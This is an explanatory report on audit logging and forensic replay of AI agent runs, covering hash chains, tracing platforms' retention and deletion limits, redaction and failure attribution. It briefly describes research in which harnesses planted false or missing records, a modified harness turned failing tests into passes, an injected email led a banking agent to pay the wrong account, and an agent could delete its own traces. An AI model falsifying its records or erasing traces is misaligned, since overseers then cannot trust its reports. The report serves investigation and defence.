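A **digital signature** is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. Nian and colleagues note that an outsider can therefore verify a signed log without relying on the system that wrote it. But if the shop holds the key, the signature is weak evidence in a dispute with the shop. An intruder could also steal the key. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey reduced this problem by replacing the secret key after every entry with a hash of the old key and destroying the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 can't compute the earlier keys, and so can't forge the earlier entries.

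An **outside copy of the latest hash** lets an investigator detect later changes to any record up to that point. If the shop had sent e93b to an independent party at 14:03, any later change to the three records would produce a final hash that didn't match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate computer, acknowledges that only such a copy would expose a privileged user's complete rewrite of the system's log.

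**Append-only storage** blocks attempts to change or delete existing records. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can detect a deletion but can't prevent it, and that prevention requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the storage, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

Where the outside copy should go depends on who needs to be convinced. *Agent Flight Recorder* considers a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time, or a transparency log, a public list that can only be added to. A public blockchain makes sense when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The paper's recorder publishes only one hash per batch of events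 to the blockchain, not their content, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

A company can use a hash chain and still delete personal data. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a digest of the sensitive text, not the text, so the operator can erase the text after the retention period, add an entry recording the erasure, and still verify the chain.

### What a valid chain does not show

*Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder, but the links between them stay intact even if other events never reached it.

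An investigator also can't tell from the chain alone whether its last records are missing. Records 1 and 2 form a valid chain even if a third once existed. Ma and Tsudik call this truncation in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They show that Schneier and Kelsey's design doesn't detect it in entries still on the original machine, unless the trusted machine knows how many entries there should be. With an outside copy of the latest hash, an investigator can detect the loss of entries up to that hash, but not later ones. If the shop sends a copy every hour, it could lose almost an hour of entries without a mismatch. A closing entry helps too, because a finished run whose log lacks one either stopped abnormally or lost its end.

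A hash chain can also preserve a false entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding harness aider a hash chain over its own log and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

The researchers also found a gap they hadn't planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nobody had altered these records, and everything in them was true.

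### Where to write the record

Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the agent's own software writes it. The other 13 keep no such log. A second model gave the same verdict for 15 of the 16 frameworks.

The place where software writes a record determines both what the record can include and whose mistakes can distort it.

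| Written by | What it can record | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own description of its actions | Anything the model omits or misreports |
| The harness | Model responses, tool calls, approvals | Its own faults, and what a script does after it starts |
| A network proxy | Requests and replies that pass through it | Local actions, and traffic that takes another route |
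| The operating system | Programs started, files changed | What the model had read, and changes at outside services |
| The receiving service | Changes in its own books | What led to the request |

Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They keep the records in a separate store so that the agent can't change them and returning to an earlier point in the conversation doesn't delete entries. Their design doesn't protect against a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store.

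Dai and colleagues added a second record that the harness didn't control. One part logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs that started and the files that changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own. The harness had left out any item that appeared only in the second record, and had added or changed any item that appeared only in its own.

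This comparison found all 28 of aider's false records. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed their rules before running three harnesses with a new model. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of the 84 untouched records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. Those false alarms fell to 1 only after the researchers had read the records and added exceptions. The tests covered five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how many false alarms a busy company would get.

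Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record. Without that record, 20 people read the same kind of altered copies, along with untouched ones. By majority vote, they identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched ones. A language model identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

A second record is useful only if the same fault can't corrupt both. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the harness's log received them, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. The operating system's record exposed all 11 of them because it held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and the test program had returned the code for failure. Similarly, if the shop's harness writes both a trace and a text log, their agreement is weak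 evidence that the harness recorded the right amount.

The company that runs the second record could also alter it. As a check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own record exactly.

### When two records disagree

Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed, its chain verifies, and it lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness didn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The investigator can't tell which happened without another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's record of which program connected.

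Elsewhere in the example, the firm has lost an hour of its authorization server's approval log, so Zhao treats an email from that hour as undecidable. If the log is complete and contains no approval for an email the agent sent, the firm's claim is false.

One such email disproves the claim, but an investigator can't confirm the claim from the agent's log alone. Zhao proves this by imagining two versions of the month with identical agent logs, except that in one version the agent also sent an unapproved email that it didn't log. An investigator with only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so can't safely confirm the claim in either. Confirmation requires an independent record that would have included the extra email. In the shop's case, one unexplained entry at the payment company would show that the agent's log is incomplete, but showing that it is complete requires the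 payment company's full list of refunds.

### OpenAI's missing audit logs

A log can also lose events by accident. OpenAI keeps an audit log for its API customers that records administrative changes, such as creating a key or removing a user. In November 2025, according to OpenAI (2026), the company split one large service into smaller ones. Engineers didn't correctly set a value that one of the new services needed to publish audit events, so the service dropped them. A separate fault in the publishing path disrupted the monitoring that should have raised an alarm, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events.

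OpenAI learned of the loss from a customer. It opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026, months after the loss began, and deployed a fix at 19:04.

Recovering the missing entries was harder. OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure for help, but Azure had no detailed history of the databases, and OpenAI's own systems hadn't kept all the changes. On 22 February, the company began rebuilding what it could from existing data. The loss affected 18 types of event. OpenAI can't restore the record of who made each change, or the network address and login session they used, because it had stored those details nowhere else. For six types, it can recover only the latest update to each item.

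An investigator could therefore learn that someone created a key during those months, but not who, which could be the most important fact in the case if an agent later misused the key. OpenAI suggests that affected customers check their own identity and change-management logs. A hash chain would not have revealed the loss, because the missing events never reached the log.

### Catching silent loss

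OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in the volume of each type of event. It also reports publishing errors that previously went unnoticed and is adding a second place to store who made each change.

Checking a log against expected volumes works best for frequent events. If the shop normally makes 40 refunds at random times over an eight-hour day, it averages five an hour, and the chance of an hour with none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. An hour with no logged refunds is therefore worth investigating. An event that happens once a week on average has a 5% chance of not happening for three weeks, so an alarm based on volume would be slow or often wrong. Small losses are also hard to detect. If a log misses four of the day's 40 refunds, the shortfall is well within the normal daily variation, which has a standard deviation of about six.

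Sequence numbers can expose a single lost event. If the harness numbers its entries and the store receives 311 and 313, entry 312 is missing. The harness has to assign the number before it sends the entry, because numbers assigned on arrival would have no gap. If every entry from one service disappears, as in OpenAI's case, no later number reveals the loss. To help detect this, the service can also report its running count to a separate system at fixed times.

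Test events can reveal missing entries even when real events are rare or no entries are arriving at all. The shop can make a harmless change every day, such as creating and removing a test key, and check that both entries arrive. It needs a separate test for each service and type of event, because a test through a service that OpenAI hadn't changed would have passed. Regular test entries also limit how much can go missing from the end of a log unnoticed. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes capacity, but a test entry every few minutes would use very little of it.

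The test should check what the entries contain as well as whether they arrive. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, August 2025) reported that Copilot could use a file without the audit entry including the file's name. Counting entries would not have detected this. Companies also need a list of the logs they expect to receive. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (SANS, 2026) warns that one missing subscription can stop audit entries for Copilot and Teams from reaching a security team, and that nothing in the remaining data would indicate the gap.

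Any check the shop uses should run outside the system it checks, so that one fault can't stop both the log and the alarm. The shop can also compare its log with the payment company's list every night, or compare a random sample to estimate how much is missing. For its riskiest actions, such as refunds, it can have the harness wait for the log store to confirm the entry before acting, but then a log failure would stop refunds too.

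## What does full capture cost, and what do commercial platforms keep?

Request capture is the most reliable way to recover what the model saw, but it stores a run's early messages again at every step, so the stored data grows much faster than the run's length.

Suppose each step adds *d* tokens to the context. An incremental log stores each addition once, which makes *dN* tokens after *N* steps. With request capture, the first request contains *d* tokens, the next 2*d* and the last *Nd*, so the total is

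*d*(1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *dN*(*N* + 1)/2

For a run of 200 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the incremental log stores 400,000 tokens and request capture stores 40.2 million. At four bytes per token, that is 1.6 MB compared with 161 MB.

This leaves out the system prompt and tool definitions, which the harness sends with every request. If they come to 20,000 tokens, they add another 16 MB. Compaction would reduce the captured requests to about 41 MB if the harness replaced the history with a short summary every 50 steps.

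### Storing each repeated block once

Nearly all of the 161 MB is duplicate data. To avoid storing it, the harness can split each request into blocks, such as one message or one tool result, and hash each block. It saves a block under its hash only if the store doesn't already have it. It saves the request as an ordered list of hashes, which an investigator can look up to rebuild the request. tianpan.co recommends the same method for model settings, since a million requests may share one set.

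The lists for the 200-step run contain 20,100 hashes. A hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, takes 32 bytes.

| Method | What the store contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental log | 200 blocks | 1.6 MB |
| Full requests | 20,100 blocks | 161 MB |
| Full requests, each block stored once | 200 blocks and 20,100 hashes | 2.2 MB |

Storing each block once therefore recovers 99.6% of the difference. Unlike a plain incremental log, the lists of hashes also stay correct when the harness shortens the history. After compaction, the next list contains the hash of the summary instead of the hashes of the old messages, so an investigator can see which blocks disappeared.

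The saving depends on the repeated text being identical. If the harness writes the current time into a 20,000-token system prompt, the prompt gets a new hash at every step and the run takes up another 16 MB. Putting the time in its own block solves this. Sharing blocks also makes losing one more harmful, because every request that included it becomes incomplete.

A company with very little storage could hash every request but keep the full text only of the parts that are hardest to recover later, mainly retrieved documents and memory notes, as Darinor (2026) suggests in *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It*. The investigator then has to rebuild the rest from old versions of the prompts and tool definitions, and can check the result against the hash.

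### What the storage costs

Suppose the furniture shop's agent completes 1,000 such runs a month, and plain cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Storing the full requests from one month of runs would cost $3.22 a month. If each block were stored only once, three years of runs would take up about 81 GB and cost $1.61 a month.

A platform that makes the data searchable charges far more. In early 2026, *General limits* from Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and tracing AI systems, listed $3 per gigabyte beyond the first 5 GB a month on the Pro plan, and another $3 per gigabyte for data kept longer than a month. The shop's full requests would cost about $467 a month before any longer retention. The 2.2 GB version would fit within the 5 GB, but the shop would have to remove the duplicates before sending the data. Its engineers would then find lists of hashes on the platform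 instead of conversations.

Storing even the full requests costs much less than running the model on them. The provider has to process the same 40.2 million tokens as input. At only 10 cents per million, that would cost $4.02 per run, while storing the run at Braintrust's rate would cost 48 cents.

Some platforms charge by the number of items recorded rather than their size. Datadog, a monitoring company, bills only for spans that record model calls. LangSmith, made by the software company LangChain, charges for each trace, and LangChain's *Pricing FAQ* counts one complete agent run as one trace. Langfuse, an open-source competitor, charges for each trace, span and quality score.

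Langfuse published a comparison in November 2026 in which 500,000 traces a month cost $621 on its own platform and $3,895 on LangSmith. Each trace in that example has ten spans. The shop's 200-step run would have about 400, one for each model call and tool call. It would cost 3.2 cents at Langfuse's list price of $8 per 100,000 items, while LangSmith would charge 0.75 cents, including longer retention. These per-run figures leave out LangSmith's monthly fee of $39 per user and Langfuse's volume discounts. Langfuse says its price advantage shrinks as traces get deeper, and for long agent runs it could disappear.

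### What the platforms record and what they drop

According to Datadog's *HTTP API Reference*, a span can hold complete messages, tool calls and their results, the text of retrieved documents, and tool definitions. Only the span's name, identifiers, times and type are mandatory, so a valid span may contain none of this content. If the sender supplies messages but no input value, Datadog fills in that value from the last message with the user's role. An investigator who read only this value could miss an instruction hidden in a tool result.

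LangSmith receives inputs and outputs both when a step starts and when it ends. LangChain's *We built SmithDB, the data layer for agent observability* explains that a step can end hours after it starts, so LangSmith's database stores each event separately and merges them when a user opens the trace. A refund call that starts just before the harness crashes can therefore still leave a record for investigators.

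Size limits can remove whole steps from a recording. In the forum thread *EU LangSmith tracing*, a customer reports that some runs never appeared in LangSmith although the application had finished normally. One model call contained 29.6 MB of data, mostly images, and LangSmith's server refused anything over about 21 MB. Someone replied that 25 MB is a hard limit and suggested sending large images as attachments, which can't be searched.

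Because each request in a run is usually longer than the last, a size limit tends to remove the latest steps, which are often the ones closest to the damage. The text in the shop's 200-step run stays well below the limit, since the last request is 1.6 MB. An agent that operates a computer through 200 KB screenshots could reach the limit after about 100 of them.

LangSmith has other limits that work the same way. LangChain's *Usage and billing* lists a maximum of 25,000 runs (LangSmith's word for steps) per trace, after which the platform rejects the rest. An agent that makes one model call and one tool call per turn would reach that limit after about 12,500 turns. LangSmith also limits how much data a customer can send per hour. Its software retries when the platform refuses data, but LangChain warns that retries can run out if the overload lasts. LangSmith could therefore lose the most interesting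 traces, such as those from an agent stuck in a loop or from hundreds of agents acting at once.

Companies that run LangSmith on their own servers can adjust the size limit, which is 25 MB by default, according to LangChain's *Why am I getting "Failed to send compressed multipart ingest" errors*. LangChain's *Why are some experiment runs missing when processing large datasets* describes a configuration in which the platform drops their runs because compressing large inputs fails silently.

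Datadog accepts spans only if their timestamps are at most 24 hours old. If the shop lost its connection to Datadog for two days, the first day's spans would arrive too late, even if the harness had saved them. Anyone with the shop's Datadog key could also backdate a span by up to 24 hours, so a span's start time does not prove when the record was made.

### How long the records last

Datadog's *Data Retention Periods*, Langfuse's *Data Retention*, Braintrust and LangChain give these periods for ordinary traces:

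| Platform | Shortest period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | 14 days | Up to 180 days |
| Langfuse, on its own servers | 30 days | 90 days or 3 years, depending on the plan |
| Langfuse, on the customer's servers | No limit by default | – |
| Datadog | 15 days | 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the plan |
| Braintrust | 14 days | 30 days on the Pro plan, extendable to 180; custom for the largest customers |

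If an accountant noticed the 900-euro refund five weeks later, the trace would no longer be available on any of the plans with the shortest retention periods. Langfuse calls the periods on its hosted plans "access windows" and says it doesn't delete data automatically unless the customer sets a retention policy. The trace might therefore still exist there after the shop lost access to it.

tianpan.co cites the EU AI Act as requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Six calendar months are always at least 181 days, so a company with that duty couldn't meet it with LangSmith's maximum of 180 days and would need a copy elsewhere. A refund agent in a furniture shop would probably not count as high-risk.

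LangSmith keeps a trace beyond 14 days if it is upgraded to longer retention. An automatic rule or quality check can upgrade it but, as with tail sampling, somebody has to set this up beforehand. Feedback entered on the website, such as an employee's note saying "Please investigate", does not extend retention. An investigator can upgrade the trace through the API by sending feedback that explicitly requests longer retention, but has to do so before the 14 days are over.

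The platforms also offer datasets, which are collections of examples for testing an agent. LangSmith keeps the inputs and outputs in a dataset indefinitely. In Langfuse, an example that only refers to a trace does not preserve the case after the trace is deleted.

When a LangSmith trace expires, its inputs and outputs are deleted, but some metadata remains and the monitoring charts keep working. The shop might still see that its agent handled 31 tickets that day but not be able to read any of them. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* states that support staff cannot restore an expired trace.

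These limits make sense for debugging. LangChain argues that most traces are useful for recent debugging, monitoring and evaluation, and that only a small share need long storage. But somebody investigating a single refund may need a trace that wasn't kept. LangChain also says it wants to charge a tenth as much for rarely used traces, but at the list prices in Langfuse's comparison, a trace with longer retention costs only 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

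### Who can delete a trace

Langfuse's *Data Deletion* describes a button that deletes a trace together with its scores and spans, even though Langfuse advertises that it writes each step once to an "immutable" table. LangChain lets a program delete up to 1,000 traces in one request, or every trace with a certain label, such as a customer's number. It says that most deletions become final within six hours.

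Changing the retention period can delete much more. In Langfuse, a project's owners and administrators can set it to as little as three days, and the platform permanently deletes anything older than the limit every night, so one administrator could erase almost the whole history overnight. LangSmith prevents this by applying a new period only to new traces, but that also means the shop can't save its old traces by lengthening the period after an incident.

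A trace may be missing because the sampler discarded it, the platform rejected it, it expired, or somebody deleted it. To check for deletion, the investigator needs the platform's audit log, which records what users did on the platform itself.

- **LangSmith** offers an audit log only on its Enterprise plan and keeps entries for up to 400 days, according to LangChain's *Audit logs*. The log concentrates on changes, though the list of recorded operations includes some that read traces.
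- **Braintrust** also limits audit logs to Enterprise customers and starts recording only when a customer upgrades, so upgrading after an incident doesn't help. Customers can pay extra to record who read their data, according to Braintrust.
- **Datadog** keeps audit entries for 90 days if the customer has turned on its Audit Trail product, and for seven days otherwise.
- **Langfuse** records who did what, when, and what changed, for both people and programs, according to Langfuse's *Audit logs* (2025).

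Records of who has read a trace matter when a customer's details leak from it, or when an employee under investigation may have read it before giving an account of events. A shop on a cheaper plan may be unable to find out who read the trace in either case.

An agent might also find the platform's key and delete its own traces. Darinor recommends giving the harness a credential that can add records but can't read, change or delete them, and giving investigators a separate one.

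### Exports and changes of terms

A company can protect its records from a platform's limits by copying them to its own storage, but platforms restrict this too. LangChain customers who signed up after 3 August 2026 can use bulk export only on the Enterprise plan. Earlier customers on the cheaper Plus plan can use it until 1 February 2027. Langfuse includes scheduled exports in its larger plans and in the version that customers run themselves.

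An exported copy can be incomplete. LangSmith's scheduled exports select steps by their start time and run ten minutes after the export period ends. A tool call that started in that period but finished an hour later could appear in the file without its result. LangSmith also leaves out feedback unless the customer asks for it, so the file might lack a reviewer's comment that the refund looked wrong.

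Platforms can change their terms while customers are relying on them. On 14 September 2026, LangChain cut LangSmith's longest retention period on its own servers from 400 days to 180 days for new traces. Langfuse now belongs to ClickHouse, which develops the database Langfuse uses, and Langfuse's *Privacy FAQ* directs privacy questions to a ClickHouse address. An investigator may therefore have to approach a company that the shop never signed up with. Langfuse's customers can run the software themselves, which gives them more control over their records if the owner changes its terms.

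Companies that switch platforms rarely move their old traces, according to Langfuse. The shop would have to keep its old account open until those traces expired, or export them before closing it.

### Copies at the model provider and in network logs

The model provider may have its own copy of a request, which is useful because the company running the agent can't alter it. Dai and colleagues used such copies to check their own record of model traffic. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default and doesn't keep it at all under a zero-data-retention contract. A company that signs such a contract to protect its customers' privacy also gives up a copy it could have checked its own log against. It then has to decide whether to keep a complete copy itself, since nobody else will have one.

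The provider's copy also can't replace the shop's own record. The shop might not be able to retrieve all of it, and it would lack the payment company's reply to the last refund if the run ended before the harness sent that reply to the model.

Network logs can show that a computer contacted a model provider or payment company even if the agent's own log is lost. Datadog keeps network traffic data for 14 days by default, and records from network devices for 15 to 90 days, depending on the plan. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be the first evidence to disappear. She is discussing employees who use AI tools without their company's approval, but the same firewalls record an approved agent's connections. She also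 describes companies that searched for logs for three days before finding that they had never stored them.

The shop should therefore first save the records that will expire soonest, even if they look less useful. A trace with 180 days left can wait until somebody has copied the firewall log.

### What redaction removes

The platforms provide tools to protect customers' privacy. Langfuse's *Managing Personal Data* describes masking, which replaces personal data in traces, and recommends attaching user identifiers so that a company can easily delete one person's records on request.

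The log should state whether the harness masked text before calling the model or only in the log. If the harness replaces a customer's name before the call, the log accurately shows what the model received. If it masks only the log, the investigator can't read part of what the model received.

Masking can also hide whether two values match. In the attacked banking run that Kekatos and colleagues describe, the agent paid an account whose number appeared only in an email. If the software had replaced every account number with `[ACCOUNT]`, the investigator couldn't have told whether the agent paid the account from the email or one from an earlier transaction. Replacing each number with its own label, such as `account-A` and `account-B`, would hide the numbers and still show which account the agent paid.

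| What the software does to a value | What the investigator can still establish | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | Very little | The value, and sometimes any sign that it existed |
| Replaces it with a general marker | That the model received a value of this kind | Which value it was, and whether two values matched |
| Replaces it with a consistent label | Whether the same value appeared in several places | The value, unless the shop keeps a separate key |
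| Encrypts it | Everything, if the shop still has the key | Everything, if it doesn't |

An ordinary hash used as a label for a short value doesn't hide the value well. There are only a billion nine-digit account numbers, so a computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. The software should use a keyed hash and store the secret key separately from the log.

Automatic masking also makes mistakes. A rule that treats long numbers as account numbers might hide an order number that the investigator needs to match two logs, but leave a customer's description of an illness visible. If a rule hid every number, the investigator could not tell from the log whether the order summary listed 90 euros or 900.

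Deleting a customer's data on request can remove every record of a failure. Suppose the customer who received 900 euros asks the shop to erase their data before the accountant notices the payment. A program that deletes every trace with that customer's number would also delete the evidence of the refund. Before deleting a record, the shop needs to check whether it belongs to a dispute and whether the law allows the shop to keep it for that purpose.

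If the shop encrypts each customer's blocks with a separate key, engineers can work with a masked copy and only investigators need access to the keys. The shop can then erase a customer's data by destroying that customer's key, which also makes any backups and exports of the encrypted blocks unreadable. The lists of hashes remain, so an investigator can still see that the model received a block at step 3 and that the shop later erased it.

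## Can a failed run be replayed, and can its cause be located?

If the furniture shop stored its requests to the model in full, or as blocks it can reassemble, it can resend the exact request that preceded the 900-euro refund and see whether the model tries to refund 900 euros again. What the shop learns depends on how the harness handles the tools, how much the model's output varies by chance, and whether the provider still offers the model.

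### Recorded results or live tools

In one kind of replay, the harness runs no tools and feeds the recorded results back to the model, so no money moves when the model calls the refund tool. This kind of replay is cheap and safe enough to run hundreds of times.

However, the recording covers only the path that the original run took. If the model searches for the chair's price instead of opening the summary, the harness has no result to return. Long runs usually reach such a point. A model that repeats each recorded request 95% of the time would get through 40 tool calls without deviating in only 13% of replays (0.95⁴⁰). The investigator can avoid this by testing one step at a time. They send the captured context of step 23, note the response, and then do the same for step 24. Every test starts from the real context, but none shows what a different response would have led to.

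In the other kind of replay, the tools run live in a restored environment. The investigator returns the files, databases and memory store to their earlier state, connects the harness to a test version of the payment service, and runs the agent. The agent can take a new path, because the tools respond to whatever it requests. But if the outcome changes, the cause may be a difference between the restored environment and the original. For example, a web page may have changed, or the test service may accept a refund that the real one would refuse.

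| | Recorded tool results | Live tools in a restored environment |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Captured contexts, tool results, the same model and settings | The starting context, the same model and settings, copies of all stored data, safe stand-ins for outside services |
| What it can show | Whether the model makes the same request from the same information | Whether the whole failure recurs, and whether a fix prevents it |
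| Where it breaks down | The model requests something new | The copy differs from the original |

An investigator can also replay a run with recorded results up to a suspicious step and live tools from there. This requires a copy of the environment as it was at that step.

### Why the same input can give a different output

The server normally chooses each token partly at random, but at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should give the same output.

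In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

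The differences begin with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the results slightly. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

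Thinking Machines Lab argues that a server generating text produces the same result every time it receives exactly the same batch. That would rule out a common explanation for varying output, that the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an early version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

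Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, had built on this work. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can therefore get repeatable output if it also keeps the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can alter responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. A company that uses a provider's server doesn't control any of this, so saving the temperature and random seed does not guarantee an exact repeat.

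Repeatable output is also of limited use to an investigator. If the original run was one of the 8 that produced "New York City", a repeatable server might produce "Queens" every time. It also wouldn't show how often the failure occurs. To estimate that, the investigator needs many runs whose output can vary.

### When the model is no longer available

If the provider has retired the model, the investigator can't replay the run. A provider may withdraw a version because it misbehaved, which is when an investigator is most likely to need it. The provider may still have the model's files, but then only the provider can replay the run.

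Sending the old context to a newer model shows only how the newer model behaves. If it also refunds 900 euros, the context is probably misleading, but the old model may have failed for a different reason. If it refunds 90, the old model could still have failed often. The shop should therefore run its replays soon after discovering a failure, while the same model is still available. It can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping the files.

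### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the captured request contains both the order summary and the old note, "Refund this customer's orders in full." The investigator sends it to the model 20 times unchanged, and the model outputs a 900-euro refund request 14 times. The investigator then replaces the note with a harmless one of similar length and sends the captured request another 20 times. The model now outputs the 900-euro refund request 3 times.

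If the note had no effect and the 17 failures fell at random among the 40 runs, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 experiments, so the note almost certainly makes this failure more likely. The size of the effect is less certain. The observed difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 73.

A single run of each version would have been much less informative. If the true failure rates are 70% with the note and 15% without it, there is only a 60% chance that the run with the note fails and the run without it succeeds. Both runs end the same way 36% of the time. In the remaining 4%, only the run without the note fails, which wrongly suggests that the note prevents failures.

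The model sometimes makes the same mistake without the note, so the experiment doesn't prove that the note caused the original refund. If the two observed rates are accurate, at most 3 of every 14 failures with the note would have happened anyway, so the probability that the note caused the original failure is at least 11/14, or about 79%. This also assumes that the model, its settings and the context were the same in the replays as in the original run.

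The experiment also does not show that the note was the only cause. The investigator might restore the note, make the order summary clearer, and find that the failures fall to 2 in 20. That would mean most of the failures needed both the note and the unclear summary, so the shop could have prevented them by correcting either one.

An investigator who tests many items needs to allow for coincidences. If they test twelve harmless items and suspect any whose result had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, they have a 46% chance of suspecting at least one. They should retest any suspicious item with fresh runs.

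Rare failures are harder to study. If the recorded input leads to the failure once in 50 runs, there is a 67% chance that 20 replays will all miss it, and the investigator needs 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the refund doesn't recur in 20 replays, that is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong.

The shop can keep the captured request as a test for later versions of its agent. Huo and colleagues note that developers rarely turn what they find in a trace into automated tests, partly because the platforms that display traces are separate from the software that runs tests. A test for an agent would also have to check a failure rate over many runs instead of a single result.

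### How well people and models find the decisive step

To run such an experiment, the investigator first needs to know which step to examine. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution, and much of their work on it concerns systems of cooperating agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method names the exact step where the decisive mistake occurred. Agent accuracy only requires the named step to belong to the right agent.

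*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When. It has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions, some of which required browsing the web. The researchers tried three ways of finding the mistake with GPT-4o: having it read the whole log at once, judge one step after another, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake.

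Judging one step after another gave the best step accuracy, an average of 14.2% over four settings, compared with the 11.6% expected from picking steps at random. Reading the whole log at once gave the best agent accuracy, 53.5%, but a step accuracy of only 8.7%. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

People also find it difficult to locate the cause of a failure. Labelling the failures in Who&When took three experts about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. But the experts identified it by reading the logs and discussing doubtful cases, not by correcting the step and rerunning the system.

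*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or repaired software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that joint accuracy is the share of a model's reported errors that have both the right place and the right category. The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and input limits kept three of the eight models from processing them.

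### Whether fuller traces help

The Who&When dataset contains what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of its failures from such logs. They built a test, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from three agent systems. A program between each system and its model recorded every request in full, along with the tool results, the agents' instructions and the system's design.

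The most accurate method that only read the record was a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy with different parts of the record missing.

| What the method could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system or its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

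Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%, but the method still named the wrong step in about 70% of runs. It also had access to the correct answer to the task, or to whether the software passed its tests, and without this information its step accuracy fell to 26%. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the researchers identified only 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third, probably because late mistakes leave clearer signs.

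Chen and colleagues then added replay. Their method proposed up to three suspect steps. For each, it reran the system to that point, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs. They stopped after three steps because chance has more influence the longer a run continues, and because many runs would have failed anyway. The replay therefore tests whether a change improves the agent's behaviour over those three steps, but not whether it would have made the run succeed.

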